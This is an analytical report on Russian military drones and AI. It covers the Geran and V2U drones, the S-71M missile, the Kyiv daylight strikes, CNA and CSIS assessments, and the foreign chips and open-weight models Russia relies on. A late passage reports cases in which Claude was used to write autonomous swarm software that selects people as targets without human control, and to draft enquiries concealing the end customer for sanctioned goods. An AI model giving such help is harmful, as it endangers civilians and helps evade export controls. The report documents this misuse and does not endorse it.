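### Gerans, a cruise missile and the attack on Kyiv

Russia is also adding autonomy to weapons that fly much further than the V2U or the Molniya, but the evidence is mostly about navigation. Its Geran drones, developed from the Iranian Shahed, carry explosives to cities hundreds of kilometres away. A Geran can hit a fixed target such as a power station by flying to its coordinates, so its designers gain most from navigation that jamming cannot disrupt. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, lists an earlier article on the newer Geran-5 and describes the drone's Susanin navigation system as jamming-resistant. This does not imply that the drone chooses its own targets.

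It is less certain whether the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile, chooses its own targets. According to The Insider, HUR reported on 12 August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in one. As with the Lancet, the module alone doesn't establish its purpose, which could be navigation, homing in on a building that planners had chosen, or searching for a target. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia also had code as evidence, but The Insider reports nothing comparable from the missile.

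Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight on 2 December 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported that Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones and that ten people were killed in the city. Kryzhanivska writes that the drones used an autonomous guidance system, and that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites. Kryzhanivska adds that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. "Autonomous guidance" could mean either navigation without satellites or target selection, so the description does not show that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets.

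The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska also cites, counts roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin argues that Russia is using the city as a test range to calibrate optical guidance for the final phase of flight, and that it studies the results in footage that residents post online. Attacking by day is consistent with this, since drones are more effective at night but an ordinary camera needs light. However, Luzghin acknowledges that daylight attacks also frighten people, so the timing alone is weak evidence about the guidance. Even a drone with optical guidance could be homing in on a building that planners picked before launch, rather than choosing its own target.

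Beskrestnov, now an adviser to President Zelensky, gave a different account of where some of the drones ended up. He said electronic warfare can neither bring them down nor redirect them, and those knocked off target strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). That sounds more like drones that lost their way than drones that searched for and chose their targets. Finding out which happened would require a readable computer from one of these drones, like the one investigators say they had in Zaporizhzhia.

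## What have Samuel Bendett, CNA and others found about Russia's military AI programmes?

Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone carried, but much less so of who designed it, who paid for it and what they plan next. Analysts who study those questions work largely from what Russians publish. One of them is Samuel Bendett, who in 2024 doubted that the Lancet's target lock was ready. He is an adviser at CNA, a federally funded research centre that works for the US Navy and other American defence agencies. In his briefing slides *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, Bendett (2021) listed the subjects of CNA's Russia Studies Program as military technology, autonomy and AI, decisions about risk and escalation, and the defence industry.

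### The picture before the invasion

The programme published its main study of the subject in May 2021, nine months before the full-scale invasion. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center after a year of compiling fortnightly newsletters on the field. They read Russian laws, official statements, product information, conference papers and military journals. For the military chapter they relied more on Russian news reports, and they warned that many people who speak and write about AI may not understand it. Their list of Russian systems included any that a report said had "AI components", even without further detail, so an entry shows only that somebody in Russia claimed the system used AI.

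The Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had already built Marker, a ground robot on which companies could test neural networks. The National Defense Management Center gathered information on Russian forces and on conflicts abroad, reportedly using AI. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said in 2019 that Russia had a database that worked like an "alarm clock". Staff would enter data on the ships, aircraft and missiles that had gathered before the war in Yugoslavia, and the software would give a warning when a similar force gathered elsewhere. Edmonds and colleagues found little information on how the system coded past conflicts or learned from mistakes.

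The defence ministry also wanted automated control systems that would link sensors, commanders and weapons. In a 2019 exercise in Crimea, one such system coordinated air defences, aircraft and ships against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. Human operators ran the system, but the ministry expected that AI would eventually find targets and divide missile strikes among them without human intervention.

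Russia was weaker in armed drones. Its drones had flown more than 23,000 missions in Syria by July 2018, but none of them could strike targets, so artillery and piloted aircraft carried out the strikes. In 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia within weeks, using combat drones and loitering munitions among other forces, and the Russian ministry called for more of both. Rostec announced that Russian forces had tested the KUB and the Lancet in Syria and would have priority in acquiring them. Russia also said it had used a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, in a large exercise in 2020. Edmonds and colleagues could not tell from the report how many drones had taken part or whether they had formed a swarm.

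Russian leaders disagreed about how much control to give such machines. President Vladimir Putin said AI systems should be "faithful assistants" under human control, while the head of the General Staff's academy, Vladimir Zarudnitsky, called the move to greater autonomy inevitable. Edmonds and colleagues found no explanation of where human control would end and independent action begin. Russia later said in Geneva that each state should decide the forms of control for itself, which does not define that boundary either.

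The obstacles they identified were mostly civilian. Russia was short of AI specialists, partly because many left for better-paid jobs abroad. Its AI firms depended on limited state money, which came with bureaucracy and duplicated effort. It was also unclear whether private companies wanted military work. Russia could experiment with autonomous vehicles but did not appear able to produce the fully autonomous ones that the Advanced Research Foundation had in mind.

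### How the war changed the assessment

Seven months into the war, CNA's short retrospective *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) judged that conditions for Russian AI had worsened and called the outlook "bleak". Sanctions had cut off hardware, many technology specialists were leaving, and partners such as Samsung and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had withdrawn. The defence ministry nonetheless created its planned AI department in August 2022. CNA's analysts had found no use of AI in Russian military activity in Ukraine, though they cautioned that AI seldom leaves visible signs.

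Russia has since put target lock on thousands of drones and probably fielded some that choose their own targets. The forecast was mainly about Russia's technology sector as a whole, so these drones don't disprove it. A country doesn't need a strong AI industry to run freely available software on a drone's small imported computer. The retrospective also noted that volunteers were supplying the army with commercial drones and training people to fly them, which was an early sign of how Russia would come to field these weapons. The analysts expected the volunteers' work to have a lasting effect.

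In *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Bendett argued that the war had exposed a wide gap between what Russia said its forces could do and what they could do, and that the same was probably true of AI. More than two years into the invasion, he found it difficult to judge whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Russia had released less information since the war began. The ministry's robotics programme for the years to 2025 was secret, although Russia had made its 2022 concept for weapons that use AI public at the United Nations.

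His overall judgement was less gloomy than the 2022 retrospective's. He wrote that the military was adding AI to loitering munitions, aerial drones and some ground robots, and that Russia would lag behind the United States and China but keep enough capability to trouble the West. He also warned that a government that feels it is falling behind may take greater risks with AI.

In Bendett's reading, Russian military thinkers expected machines to replace people eventually but wanted humans "firmly in the loop" for now. The V2U drones without modems that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 suggest that practice has since moved ahead of that doctrine, so the doctrine is a poor guide to what a particular Russian drone does.

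### Kronshtadt and the garage workshops

CSIS found a clear example of the gap Bendett described in Kronshtadt, a private company that depended on government contracts and makes the large Orion reconnaissance and strike drone. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would command up to ten smaller drones and reassign tasks among them in flight. It called the smaller drones Molniya, but they were jet-powered and unrelated to the foam-and-plywood Molniya that later struck Zaporizhzhia.

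Kronshtadt announced in 2023 that another drone manufacturer would help develop software for controlling swarms, which CSIS took as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempts had failed. Grom was still in development a year later. CSIS found no public evidence that such a swarm had ever been used in combat, and the Ukrainian soldiers it consulted could not confirm that one had. Russia readily sends half-finished weapons to the front, so the lack of sightings is fairly strong evidence that the swarm never worked. The Orion also fell short of Kronshtadt's claims of growing autonomy. Ukrainian forces shot it down repeatedly, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no computer of the kind that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

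Civilian engineers and volunteers working in garages developed the cheap Molniya drone. After it proved effective at the front, the government paid to expand production and a company called Sudoplatov took charge of manufacturing. Andrei Belousov, who succeeded Shoigu as defence minister, has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly" of drones. In August 2025, the Kalashnikov group also began working with Project Archangel, a volunteer network, to pick independent developers' designs for mass production.

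CSIS concludes that Russia does better when the state waits to see what works and then pays for it. The contrast between Kronshtadt and the Molniya supports this but somewhat overstates the case, because the Molniya was unusually successful. CSIS mentions hundreds of other garage projects that never received such backing. The V2U, the most autonomous drone in the study, can't be counted as evidence for either approach because nobody has established who developed it. The comparison does show that a company's plans for autonomy are a bad predictor of what will appear at the front.

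### The Unmanned Systems Forces

The state has treated training the same way. Russia entered the war without a structured programme to teach soldiers to fly drones, so volunteers set up their own schools. Archangel alone opened centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine, and trained thousands of people in courses of two to three months.

In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre, partly on this model. Rubicon absorbed experienced volunteer formations. Its operators fight, then set up drone schools along the front to teach what they have learned. Ukrainian units reported that Russian tactics changed abruptly after Rubicon arrived, including more attacks on the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews depend on.

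In December 2024, Belousov announced a separate branch of the armed forces for drones. Russia formally established it in 2025 as the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as its leading formation. The branch may open its own academy in 2027. CSIS thinks training has mattered more to Russia's progress than any single technical advance, though the quality is uneven, and some contract soldiers reach the front after only three weeks of training in total.

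### From one command system to many small programs

The ministry's plans for command software have changed more than its plans for drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, traces the effort to build one automated system for the whole military back to the early 2000s. The ministry wrote standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, but never got the system working throughout the forces. Bondar blames organisation more than technology. She writes that the state institutes were good at building missiles but not software, and that they still collected users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

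One part of that effort, a "unified tactical-level control system", had looked promising before the war. A Russian arms exporter showed it at a fair in Abu Dhabi in early 2021, and Edmonds and colleagues cited a Russian article that compared it favourably with a failed American project. Bondar found that the system had suffered from unreliable data links, poor integration between units and weak resistance to jamming. Edmonds and colleagues had reported the Russian claim accurately in their 2021 study, but they had little means of testing it with the sources they used.

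Russian soldiers meanwhile improvised with civilian software. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it because they had nothing comparable. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware spread among soldiers and copied their locations and files.

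Unidentified developers built a replacement called Glaz/Groza. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and marks it in Glaz, which works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza. Groza calculates how to aim the gun, and an officer tells the crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the impact and Groza calculates a correction. Bondar writes that this cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes. The gain comes from automating communication and arithmetic. None of these steps needs AI, and a person chooses the target.

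The ministry has also narrowed its aims. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to give units in the field a shared picture of the battle, and the following month the ministry convened a council on software for managing drones. Russia needed such software because drones carried out up to 80 per cent of its fire missions, according to a deputy head of the Unmanned Systems Forces. Earlier that year, Russian military scholars had admitted that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in this kind of software. Their admission is more believable than a boast would be, although researchers who want funding have reason to stress a gap.

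These plans involve AI mainly through data. In 2025 the ministry began building a database of drone strikes that links each video to the operator's personal number to prevent falsified results. The ministry also intends to train AI models on the material. But much of the evidence for the database comes from a ministry video of Belousov visiting a command post, and Bondar thinks the video is most likely part of a propaganda effort.

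Russian specialists rate their own software for interpreting images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, and their software for interpreting text at only 1 to 3. A 6 usually means a prototype has worked in realistic tests, and a 9 means a system has been proven in use. The low score for text matters because officers spend over 55 per cent of their planning time on paperwork, where software that understands documents would help most.

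### American chips and Chinese middlemen

The drones depend heavily on foreign electronics. In January 2026, HUR's public database listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons. CSIS narrowed these to 705 parts from drones that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies based in the United States accounted for the largest share of each type.

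| Component | Number found | Share from US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Companies headquartered in China accounted for less than 9 per cent of the parts CSIS counted. This is consistent with the usual view of China as Russia's main supplier, because China's importance lies in passing on parts made by other countries' companies. Direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after 2022, and shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. India has become another route, and its exports to Russia have included servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other computing parts.

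CSIS included every processor that could in theory run AI, so a part's presence among the 705 does not show that a drone was autonomous. HUR's interest in sanctions also gives it a reason to document Western parts more thoroughly than Chinese ones, though the selection would have to be very lopsided to explain the 69 per cent US share in memory by itself. Export controls have not kept these parts out of Russian drones, and CSIS expects further restrictions to be difficult because most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics.

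Russia is also short of the much larger computers needed to train AI models. Its national strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. Missing that target would hinder Russia's work on large models more than it would hinder the V2U, whose software is small enough to run on the drone.

### Borrowed models

Russian developers partly make up for this shortage by using open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and adapt them. CSIS names Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

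The evidence for military use is stronger for machine vision than for language models. There is physical evidence that the V2U uses machine vision, reportedly the freely available YOLOv5. For language models, Bondar relies largely on civilian job listings from start-ups and research groups seeking people who can work with them. She found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big Russian technology companies and the defence ministry, and expects volunteers to adapt the models for military tasks instead.

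Some Russian developers have also used closed American models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described several cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one, a Russia-based team used Claude from May 2026 to write software for a swarm of small attack drones. The team designed the software so that an onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation with no human in the loop. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic mentions no flights.

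Anthropic judged that the engineers were probably freelancers and not part of the Russian state. They claimed funding from the defence ministry and the Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic could not verify this. The case is good evidence that some Russian engineers want drones that select people as targets, but weak evidence of what the army will buy. It comes from the engineers' own working files rather than from marketing material.

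Two other cases relate to Russia's need for foreign technology. In one, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, and to draft enquiries that hid the real customer. In the other, hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage stole the complete development software for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

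Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases, but it can only see what happens on its own service, and people can open new accounts. The maker of an open-weight model has no account to close and cannot take back a copy once a Russian developer has downloaded it.

### Where the analysts differ

In 2024 Bendett could not say whether Russia had used AI-enabled weapons, while CSIS now thinks it has probably used a fully autonomous one. Most of this difference is due to timing, because the V2U's first known combat use came nine months after Bendett's report. The rest is due to sources. Bendett and his CNA colleagues worked mainly from Russian-language publications, which describe plans and budgets but seldom results. For its drone study, CSIS also followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and used Ukrainian examinations of wreckage. Bondar's command study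 relies more on Russian journals, official statements and Telegram, so its account of what the software achieves in combat is less reliable than the drone study's account of what the weapons contain.

CNA and CSIS disagree more substantially about the role of the Russian state. The CNA team thought dependence on government money slowed innovation, while CSIS credits that money with turning a garage project into a weapon that Russia launches by the thousand. Both can be right if the state is bad at inventing drones but good at mass-producing them. Moscow is now tightening its control over AI. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. A draft law published in March would regulate civilian AI closely but exempt defence. CSIS expects this centralisation to limit openness and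 innovation, though the exemption could leave the military's own developers as free as they are now.
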